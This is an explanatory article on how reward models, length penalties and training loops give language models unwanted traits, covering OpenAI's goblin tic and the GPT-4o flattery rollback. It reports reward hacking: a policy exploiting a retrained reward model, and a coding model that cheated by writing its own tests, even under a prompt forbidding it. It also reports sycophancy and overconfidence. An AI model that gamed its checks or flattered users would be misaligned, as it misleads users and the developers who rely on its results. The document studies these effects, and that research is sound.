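At deployment, temperature can change how often a trait appears even if the model stays the same. Suppose again that one opening token determines whether an answer is flattering, and that training raises that token's probability from 45% to 55%. At T = 1, flattery rises by 10 percentage points. At T = 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, it rises from 0% to 100%. Both measurements are correct, but the second makes a small change look like a new behaviour. If the probability had risen from 5% to 45%, a test at T = 0 would have shown no change.

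Two studies of sycophancy vary the deployment temperature. In *SPINE* (2026), a simulated user argues with a model over many turns, and the benchmark records how often the model gives up its position. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rate after 25 turns was between 91% and 93% at all four temperatures tested, and it did not consistently rise or fall with temperature. Rates this high leave little room for an increase, but the results after 5 turns were also similar across temperatures. *Beacon* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Mixtral 8×7B and Gemma 2 27B by asking them to choose between two responses. Between T = 0.5 and T = 1, their behaviour was mostly stable, with slight changes in hedging and tone. At high temperatures, some models stopped following the instructions, which makes their answers hard to interpret.

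Ordinary changes in temperature therefore don't seem to affect sycophancy much in these models. Neither study compares a model with its own base policy, so neither can show whether temperature changes the apparent effect of training.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the model picks one. In top-p sampling, the model chooses only among the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, such as 0.95. If a flattering token has a probability of 3% and falls in the discarded 5%, flattery that depends on it never appears in the samples, so best-of-N can't select it. Truncation could therefore hide a rare bias in the base policy until training makes it more common. There appear to be no published experiments that vary only truncation and measure a reward-model bias.

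The value of N at deployment matters most when developers select with the same reward model they trained against, because its bias then affects both training and selection. In the earlier toy case, optimisation at β = 0.5 raised agreement with users from 20% to 65%. If agreeing responses still always score higher, best-of-4 would raise it to 98%. An evaluation that draws one response per prompt would miss this second increase. There would be no second increase at T = 0, because all four samples would be identical.

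## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Developers who find that a reward model favours some trait often correct the reward and train again. This is also an attribution experiment, because it changes one part of the reward while the base policy, algorithm and sampling settings stay the same. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Max Lamparth, Daniel Fein and colleagues, describes such an experiment with a length penalty. The penalty shortened the model's answers but also made the model less accurate and slightly more confident.

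### Twelve training runs

Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward model was the Skywork-Llama-8B model from Fein's audit. They subtracted λ points from its score for every 100 tokens:

reward = r(x,y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100

The runs used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four seeds for each value and β fixed at 0.02. Each run lasted 600 steps and updated only a small set of added weights.

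They then had the twelve policies and the base model answer 1,000 free-response questions from TriviaQA and give the probability that each answer was right. They also gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and tested whether they drop a correct answer when the user objects. Ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Base model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
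| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| Drops a correct answer | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher confidence for the other 4. The model's confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The chance that a random correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

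### What the comparison can attribute

The runs at λ = 0 used the same base policy, reward model, algorithm and prompts, but confidence and accuracy stayed at the base model's level. The shift therefore came from the length penalty rather than from RLHF alone.

That second conclusion applies only to these short runs. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that RLHF tends to make models overstate their confidence, and that the reward models used for PPO give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whether or not the responses are good. Longer training without a penalty might have produced overconfidence here too.

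The damage is clear only at the stronger penalty. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as the base model's, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were within the margin of error. A developer who wanted only to undo the growth in length might have stopped there. Lamparth and colleagues consider λ = 4 an intermediate point whose effects four seeds were too few to detect. This is plausible, since accuracy fell at each step.

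It is less certain how the penalty lowered accuracy and raised confidence. Lamparth and colleagues argue that it redirected optimisation from length to confidence, which they call bias substitution. Fein's audit showed that the reward model favours confident answers, but Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether that preference caused the change. A training run that rewarded only brevity, with no reward model, would help test this. If accuracy still fell and confidence still rose, pressure to be brief would be enough to explain the result.

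They also didn't count refusals. An increase in refusals would lower TriviaQA accuracy without any new false beliefs. They consider this unlikely, but they cite work by Miao and colleagues in which three larger models trained with a similar length penalty became too ready to refuse. That work describes the refusals only qualitatively and doesn't compare them with an unpenalised run.

Results from one small model and one reward model show that a length penalty can do this kind of harm, but not how often it happens or whether confidence is usually the trait that changes. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%, much wider than 1,000 questions per run would produce by themselves, so the four seeds must have differed considerably.

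### Two correlated traits

A simple model shows how correcting one bias can enlarge another. Suppose a reward model scores a response as

r = a · length + b · confidence + w · quality

with each trait measured in standard deviations from the base policy's average. Suppose also that the traits are normally distributed in the base policy's responses, that length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and σ with quality, and that confidence and quality are uncorrelated. At the KL-regularised optimum, the averages move by

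confidence: (b + ρ·a)/β

quality: (w + σ·a)/β

Each trait changes because of its own reward and the rewards for traits correlated with it. This is the covariance formula from the analysis of sycophancy, applied to several traits at once.

Models often write more when they are unsure, because they hedge, so ρ is probably negative. If ρ = −0.5, a = 1, b = 0.5 and β = 1, confidence doesn't change during training, because the reward for length favours hedged answers and exactly offsets the reward for confidence. If a developer removes the reward for length, the reward for confidence stays the same but is no longer offset, so confidence rises by half a standard deviation. This would explain why confidence stayed flat at λ = 0 even though the reward model favours it.

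Removing the reward for length can also reduce the gain in quality if longer answers tend to be better. With σ = 0.3 and w = 1, the gain falls from 1.3 to 1.0 standard deviations. Quality in this example still ends up above the base policy's level, whereas TriviaQA accuracy fell 15 points below the base policy's. The penalty at λ = 8 may have more than cancelled the reward for length, or something this model leaves out may have caused the drop.

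An audit on a fixed test set could miss all of this. Suppose the test responses come from other models, and length and confidence are uncorrelated in them. The audit would correctly show that the correction removed the preference for length and left the preference for confidence unchanged, as intended. But the change in the policy depends on ρ, which describes the base policy's responses, not the test set.

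### What a fixed test set can't settle

Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases in which the test set, reward model, correction, β and each response's true quality are the same. Any score computed on the test set is therefore the same in all four, even if it uses the true quality. Only the base policy differs, and each case has a different outcome after optimisation.

The table gives a version of their construction with a, b, w and β all equal to 1. (The published version uses a positive correlation between the two unwanted traits. The correlation is negative here, so that confidence rises.)

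| Outcome of removing the reward for length | ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bias substitution | −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Their taxonomy has two more categories. In a "silent non-op", quality and other unwanted traits stay the same. "Audit-distribution sensitivity" means the outcome depends on which test set the developer used to estimate the correction.

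The definitions count any change in another unwanted trait, whatever its direction. A length correction that also made a policy less sycophantic, with no change in quality, would therefore count as bias substitution, even though it reduced both biases.

The proof assumes that the policy reaches the exact optimum and that the test responses come from a different distribution than the base policy's responses. The second assumption holds for standard reward-model benchmarks, but a developer who knows β can avoid it by sampling from the base policy and weighting the samples by exp(r/β), as described earlier, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one.

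The result also doesn't make benchmarks useless, because it shows only that identical scores can accompany different outcomes, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO.

A matching positive result gives a test that always separates the four outcomes. The test is to train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then compare the average true quality of their responses and the average of every other unwanted trait. This result is close to true by definition, since the same quantities define the outcomes. The difficulty lies in the assumptions, which require a list of the unwanted traits in advance and a trustworthy measure of quality. The test can't detect substitution into a trait that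 isn't on the list, or a change that leaves the average the same.

### Two published length corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing corrections under best-of-64 selection. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated the responses, and the five reward models from Fein's audit scored them. One correction, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fits a smooth curve of score against length across many responses and subtracts it from the scores. The other is the direction-removal method of Fein and colleagues.

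On prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all responses were pooled. Within prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-N, which compares only responses to the same prompt, whereas the pooled correlation also reflects differences between prompts.

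The win rates below compare the responses selected with each correction against those selected without it, adjusted for length. Above 50%, the correction helped.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | After calibration | Win rate | After removing the direction | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | +0.005 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
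| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | +0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | +0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | +0.041 | 51.8% |

Calibration reversed the sign of the correlation for all three Skywork models, so they favoured shorter answers. On grade-school maths problems, it left all five reward models favouring longer answers instead, and accuracy with the AllenAI model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

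Most of these effects on quality are small. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports an average gain of 3.11 points across 33 reward models on RewardBench, and better length-adjusted win rates after RLHF. Lamparth and colleagues left the method's strength at its default. Three of them also helped develop the rival correction, which did better in most of their tests.

Removing the direction from the AllenAI model brought its within-prompt correlation close to zero, but the selected responses got worse. The model's mild preference for shorter answers may have carried real information about quality, or the correction may have removed something else. Lamparth and colleagues can't say which, because the only trait they measured in the selected responses was length. The experiment shows that a correction can pass a pooled test and still lead to worse selected responses, but not that one bias replaced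 another.

### Length and flattery

A length penalty could also favour sycophancy, because sycophantic responses can be shorter than others. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 125 characters shorter than others, after adjusting for the model and the post.

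The link depends on how one measures sycophancy. When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on the same posts, the verdict was not reliably associated with response length. An earlier abstract of the paper reported that the link reversed when human and language-model judges disagreed, but the current abstract omits this. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also increased the other, so a length penalty might reduce sycophancy in that setting.

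The twelve training runs don't settle the question. How often policies dropped correct answers when challenged showed no clear trend as the penalty grew, but yielding to an objection is different from endorsing someone's conduct.

### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in reward models or preference training, and found that none had enough reported evidence to establish success by their standard. With five of the methods, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the reviewers' own best-of-64 tests. The papers on another 12 reported better policies but didn't measure a full list of other unwanted traits. The papers on the remaining 13 didn't isolate the method's effect on the quality of a policy's responses.

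A method that doesn't meet this standard may still work. The standard is new and strict, and a few of the papers did track length or refusals in the trained policy. But none measured the policy's confidence, even though a length penalty discourages hedging.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) offers some independent evidence that fixing known biases isn't enough. The researchers collected responses in which a policy had exploited a reward model, paired them with better responses to the same prompts, and retrained the reward model on the pairs. A policy trained against the new reward model still learned to exploit it, mostly in different ways. The policy's scores on a separate benchmark, MindEval, rose and then fell while its reward kept rising. Some of the new exploits might have appeared without the retraining, since two runs against the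 same reward model can also produce different exploits. Repeating the original run with new seeds would show how much the exploits vary by chance.

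## Two production cases at OpenAI: goblins and flattery

Researchers who train small models can repeat a run with one part of the training changed, but a company that finds odd behavior in a released model usually has to infer the cause from records that weren't designed as an experiment. OpenAI has done this publicly twice, after its GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins and after an update to GPT-4o flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

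### How the goblins came to light

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and it says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

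Staff and users noticed a larger rise with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the creature mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The goblin habit clustered in Nerdy conversations, but that doesn't show which stage of training produced it. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. However, every Nerdy conversation began with a system prompt (instructions the model reads before the user's message) telling the model to use language playfully and enjoy the world's strangeness. A model that had picked up goblin jokes in pretraining would also tell them mostly when asked to be playful. People who choose Nerdy may also ask for different things.

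### The audit of the reward

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses the model had produced to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others containing neither word. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This reward gap was measured on the policy's own rollouts, so it is good evidence that training on this reward would make creatures more common, but poor evidence that the reward favoured the words themselves. The compared responses had only the task in common, although a commentary, *the goblins are the paperclips*, describes the alternatives to the creature responses as equivalent. The responses with goblins may also have been funnier or more playful. Hahm's public reward models had the same kind of positive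 gap for a keyword that they penalised on matched pairs.

The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how strong the preference was. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but 16 out of 21 is the smallest count that gives this percentage. If there were 21 independent datasets, a reward with no preference would reach 76.2% or more about 1.3% of the time, and the chance that at least one reward would do so is higher because OpenAI examined several. Still, the reward that stood out belonged to the personality where the goblins clustered, which makes a coincidence much less likely.

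### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions came from other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked the rate of goblin mentions during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Since the prompt didn't change, training must have caused the rise in conversations that used it. OpenAI infers that the rise in conversations without the prompt was a side effect of the Nerdy training.

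Such a side effect is possible because the model uses the same weights with and without the prompt. If training multiplied the word's probability by about the same factor everywhere, both rates would show equal relative growth, for example from 1% to 5% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.05% without it. However, something else in the same run, such as another reward, could also have raised both rates. An otherwise identical run without the Nerdy reward would settle the question, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

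Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled version of the goblin case with supervised fine-tuning. They generated answers to 10,000 ordinary prompts, kept those that mentioned a goblin, and fine-tuned small open models on them under different system prompts, including the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. In some runs, they first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it on the same behaviour under a specific one. The table gives averages over three specific prompts.

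| Goblin training | Goblin rate under the specific prompt | Goblin rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under the specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A model that started without the habit learned to show it almost only under the training prompt. In a model that already had the habit, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46% to 68%. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, the effects of the Nerdy training could have spread more to other prompts in later generations, which already mentioned goblins without being asked to be nerdy.

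Reinforcement learning can also spread a behaviour beyond the training prompt when the model did not show that behaviour before training. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on coding problems where it could cheat by supplying its own test. The training prompt described the model as an expert programmer. Cheating rose from 0% to 50% under that prompt, to 42% with no system prompt, and to 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating. Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviour tended to spread further when the training prompt's internal representation was close to that of the default assistant. This may explain why cheating learned under the programmer prompt spread so easily.

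They also tested a remedy, a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour when there is no special prompt. In the coding experiment, it cut cheating to at most 0.2% under all four prompts and kept most of the gain in accuracy. After Qwen3-4B learned the goblin habit as "a helpful assistant", the penalty lowered the rate under other prompts from 39% to 4.5% but did not lower it under the training prompt.

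### From one model generation to the next

OpenAI attributes the habit's persistence to a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses mention creatures, so creatures become more common in the rollouts. Developers then reuse rollouts as supervised fine-tuning examples or preference data. The next model learns from them and already has the habit when reinforcement learning begins.

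OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", which is direct evidence that the material for this loop existed. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Reusing model output was not new, since OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the supervised examples as written by humans or existing models. But finding these examples in the data doesn't show how much they contributed, and OpenAI doesn't say how common they were.

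A loop like this changes the answer to "which stage caused it?" Suppose reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a goblin by 5 in every generation, and fine-tuning on rollouts gives the next base policy the same goblin rate as the model that produced them.

| Generation | Base policy | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 11.1% |

The reward caused every increase in the table, but by the third generation the base policy already mentions goblins 24 times as often as the first one did. If a developer removed the reward at that point, the model would still have a rate of 2.4%. A developer who compared the third model only before and after reinforcement learning would see less than a fivefold increase and might wrongly attribute the rest to the base policy.

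It is less clear whether fine-tuning adds to the growth. OpenAI writes that it makes the model "even more comfortable" with the tic. But in experiments by Roe and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning rarely amplified traits, and when it did, the text usually also degenerated into repeated fragments or strings of emoji. So fine-tuning probably passed on the goblin tic without making it more frequent, unless OpenAI favoured high-scoring rollouts when it chose the examples.

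In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical analysis of this kind of selection, in which models are trained repeatedly on outputs that users picked. Without other data, whichever output starts with an advantage eventually dominates. With enough reference data mixed in, training instead leads to a single stable outcome that doesn't depend on the starting point. How far OpenAI's loop could amplify a trait would therefore depend on how much of the training data came from outside the loop.

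Preference data may also limit such a loop more than supervised examples do, because the habit eventually appears in both responses in most pairs, as it did for Hahm and colleagues. A supervised example has no rejected response to offset the habit in the chosen one.

### What the fixes can show

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Based on the figures above, mentions should have fallen by about two thirds if former Nerdy users then saw them only as often as everyone else. The drop confirms that the personality produced many of the mentions in ChatGPT, but it is not evidence about the reward, because retiring a personality doesn't undo the training.

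A better test of OpenAI's explanation would be whether a model trained without the suspected cause mentions creatures less often. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words, but its account includes no results from a model trained after both changes. Even a large drop in creature mentions would not show which change was responsible.

GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. The Nerdy prompt can't explain this increase, so the habit must have become part of how the model writes by default. This is the account's strongest evidence that removing the personality from the product was not enough. The increase fits the loop, but it doesn't show that the supervised data was the cause, because OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 also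 trained on the old reward.

OpenAI gave Codex, which runs GPT-5.5, an instruction never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction. It changes what the model writes but not its weights, so a count of goblins in Codex's output would understate the model's tendency to mention them. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders can compare its output with and without it.

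### Why would a reward favour goblins?

In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain this or say whether the grader was a trained reward model, a language model given a list of criteria, or something else. The simplest possibility is that the grader rewarded playful writing and the model's playful writing happened to contain creatures, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking. Alternatively, the grader may have rewarded the goblins themselves, perhaps because of a quirk in its own training.

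Rescoring edited responses could separate these explanations. Each answer would need three versions: one with the goblin metaphor, one with an equally playful metaphor about something else, and one with no metaphor. If the first two scored the same and the third scored lower, the grader was rewarding playfulness. *Not X, but When* (2026) similarly used minimally edited answers to study a writing tic in Mandarin. Several reward models preferred answers with the tic even when the versions were similar in general quality. The study also traced the tic across the training stages of open models, which OpenAI could do with its own checkpoints.

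A grader could also pass on a preference for goblins by scoring text that never mentions them, but that is less likely here. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge model a favourite animal and had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers, none of which named an animal. In 17 of 46 valid set-ups, a model trained with GRPO on those scores shifted towards the judge's favourite. The shifts were small, roughly a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from a different model family. The goblin case can be explained more directly, because the word appeared in the responses and the grader could reward it there.

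### The GPT-4o update

*the goblins are the paperclips* points out that OpenAI could catch this habit because a text search finds it. Flattery is harder to count. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

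OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May describes several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

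Changes that look harmless individually can still do this together, as the theory of sycophancy shows. Suppose a base policy flatters 20% of the time, β is 0.2, and flattering answers score 1 point less than plain ones. Suppose also that three changes each narrow this gap by 0.4 points.

| Changes made | Reward gap for flattery | Flattery after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.2% |
| Any one | −0.6 | 1.2% |
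| Any two | −0.2 | 8.4% |
| All three | +0.2 | 40% |

A tester who tried each change separately would find flattery in about 1% of answers and might reasonably approve all three. The changes seem to interact strongly when measured in percentage points, but they don't interact at all in odds, since each multiplies the odds of flattery by 7.4. The real changes may well have interacted on either scale, but changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together without interacting in odds.

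OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither post reports a training run that left out any of the changes. Restoring the old version showed that the update caused the problem, but it didn't show which part of the update was responsible. Retraining several times, leaving out a different change each time, would show whether removing any single change was enough to prevent the problem.

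The tests before launch had mostly gone well. OpenAI's behaviour evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI says it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, in such trials, and the update had added the same kind of rating as a reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, so this result was weak evidence that the answers had improved.

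Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the user trial's good results, a decision it later called wrong. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in about a day because the previous version flattered users less. It had no similar fallback for GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.4 also mentioned goblins. A new model trained on unfiltered outputs from either model could pick up the habit.

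## Measuring a trait at each step of a reinforcement-learning run

OpenAI tracked the rate of goblin mentions during training, so it knew when they rose. Any developer who saves checkpoints (copies of the model's weights) can do the same, but a rising rate doesn't show how the rise happened. In their work on trait hitchhiking, Soubki and colleagues learn more from the checkpoints by using an equation from evolutionary biology to split the change at each step into two parts.

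### The Price equation for one update

Let π_t be the policy at checkpoint t, and let g_t(x,y) measure the trait in response y to prompt x. The trait's level, T_t, is the average of g_t over the policy's responses to a fixed set of prompts. An update makes some responses more likely and others less likely, by the ratio

ω(x,y) = π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x)

A response with ω = 1.5 has become half again as likely. Averaged over the old policy's responses, ω is exactly 1, because the new probabilities also sum to one. (This assumes that the new policy gives no response that was impossible before.)

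Weighting by ω turns an average over the old policy's responses into an average over the new policy's. The change in the trait is therefore

T_{t+1} − T_t = E_t[ω · g_{t+1}] − E_t[g_t]

Write g_{t+1} as g_t + Δg, where Δg is the change in the score of one and the same response:

T_{t+1} − T_t = ( E_t[ω · g_t] − E_t[g_t] ) + E_t[ω · Δg]

Since ω averages 1, the bracket is a covariance:

T_{t+1} − T_t = Cov_t(ω, g_t) + E_t[ω · Δg]

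This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how a trait's average in a population changes from one generation to the next. The first term, selection, is positive when responses with more of the trait become more likely. The second term, transmission, is the change that comes from the same responses having different trait scores after the update.

For a trait of the output, transmission is zero because a given answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. Δg is therefore 0, and selection accounts for the whole change. If flattery rises from 20% to 26% of responses, flattering answers have an average ω of 1.3, and the covariance is 1.3 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.06. The scoring method has to stay the same throughout the run, since switching to a newer judge model halfway through will produce changes that have nothing to do with the policy. Transmission matters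 for traits measured inside the network, because an update can change how the model represents the same text.

The covariance that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy is the special case of the Price equation in which a single step takes the policy to the KL-regularised optimum, where ω = exp(r/β)/Z. The Price equation holds for every update, including one from a badly tuned algorithm, whether or not the policy reaches an optimum.

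### Estimating selection from two checkpoints

To estimate selection, Soubki and colleagues sample responses from the earlier checkpoint and score each one for the trait. They then run the same text through both checkpoints, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each, and calculate

ω = exp( log π_{t+1}(y|x) − log π_t(y|x) )

The covariance of ω and the trait across the sample estimates how much one update changes the trait. Adding up these estimates over successive updates gives the total change since the start of training.

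The checkpoints need to be close together because small changes in token probabilities multiply over a whole response. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the response becomes about seven times as likely. When a few responses have very large ratios, they dominate the estimate. The effective sample size, (Σω)²/Σω², is a standard measure of this, and is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative. In a maths experiment with 512 responses per step, it was between 369 and 485 for neighbouring checkpoints, but between 6 and 12 for checkpoints three updates apart at the start of training. A developer who saves a checkpoint only every few hundred updates probably couldn't use this estimator.

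For an output trait, E_t[ω · g] is the trait's level at the later checkpoint, which one could also measure by sampling from that checkpoint. If the two measurements match, the sample was large enough. The match doesn't confirm a theory of training, because the equation is true by definition. Since each response has its own ω, a developer can also use the ratios to see which responses became more likely and what else they have in common.

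### Following a user's hint

Soubki and colleagues first tried this on a form of sycophancy. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on four-option arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Most prompts contained a hint, such as "My guess is B." The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, whether or not the answer matched the hint.

The training hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control group had no hints. Each condition had three seeds, and within a seed every condition used the same questions in the same order.

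The test used 512 further questions, each asked twice with hints naming different wrong options. The measure of sycophancy is how often the model picks a wrong option when the hint names it, minus how often it picks that same option when the hint names the other wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it always answers B, and a model that always copies them scores 1.

After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The hint made almost no difference for models trained with less reliable hints or none. Averaged over seeds, the summed selection estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

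The reward depended only on correctness, but it could still favour following or avoiding hints, depending on how often they were right. If hints are right 75% of the time, a policy that copies them gets an average reward of 0.75, probably more than such a small model would get by calculating. Answers that match the hint then have a higher mean reward than answers that don't. At 25%, this gap disappears for a model that ignores hints, because with four options such a hint is no more accurate than a guess. At 10%, the reward favours avoiding the hinted option, but the models barely learned to do so, perhaps because it would raise a guessing model's accuracy only from 25% to 30%.

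The runs used the same base policy, reward rule, algorithm and questions, so the reliability of the hints must explain the difference between them. This comparison, rather than the Price equation, identifies the cause. Training also used no probability-ratio clipping, KL penalty or division by length, so none of these could have contributed. Real users are usually right about the facts they mention, so a perfectly accurate reward could have the same effect on a larger model when the model can't check what they say.

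### Features inside the network

In the second experiment, Soubki and colleagues measured traits that don't appear in the text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activations down into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. With it, they tracked features at a middle layer of Qwen3.5-2B-Base while training the model on grade-school maths with GRPO. From 32,768 features they chose 15: the five most active in correct answers before training, the five most active in wrong answers, and five unrelated to correctness. For each feature, they scored a response by the feature's highest activation anywhere in it.

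At first, they updated only the layers after the one they were measuring. A given text then always produced the same activations at that layer, so transmission was zero. Over 20 updates in each of three runs, the estimated and measured changes correlated at 0.98 for the ten features related to correctness, with a slope of 1.02.

Features associated with correct answers mostly became more active, and those associated with wrong answers less active. A feature's correlation with reward before training therefore predicted the direction of its change fairly well, but not the size. Feature activity levelled off after three to five updates, while accuracy on the training questions kept rising, from 16% early in the run to 63% at the end.

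When they trained all the layers, transmission became important for some features. It was on average 55% as large as the measured change for the five features associated with correct answers, but only 2% as large for the five associated with wrong answers.

Over the first three updates, selection raised one feature's average activation by about 0.10, because responses containing the feature became more likely. Transmission lowered the average by about 0.15, because the same text now activated the feature less. Someone tracking only the average would have seen a fall of about 0.05 and might have concluded that training had selected against the feature.

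These were the updates with an effective sample size of 12 or less, so Soubki and colleagues checked the result without using ratios. They drew 512 new responses from each of the two checkpoints and scored the later checkpoint's responses twice, once with each model:

selection = later responses, earlier model − earlier responses, earlier model

transmission = later responses, later model − later responses, earlier model

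The signs were the same in all three runs, and the sizes were similar. This version works even when the checkpoints are far apart, so it is more practical for a developer who has saved only a few.

### Splitting selection by reward

Selection for a trait can come from more than the reward, because the ratio ω reflects everything that went into the update. This includes the reward, the algorithm's clipping and normalisation, which rollouts the policy happened to draw, and learning carried over from other prompts. When random rewards made Qwen write more Python code, selection for code was positive even though the rewards didn't depend on it. Soubki and colleagues count a trait as hitchhiking if the reward doesn't explicitly target it but its selection over a run isn't zero, so writing Python code was a hitchhiking trait in this case.

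The equation also cannot forecast anything by itself. A developer needs the later checkpoint to calculate selection, so the calculation is possible only after the update. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as accounting. A forecast would require further assumptions about how the policy and its correlations change as training continues.

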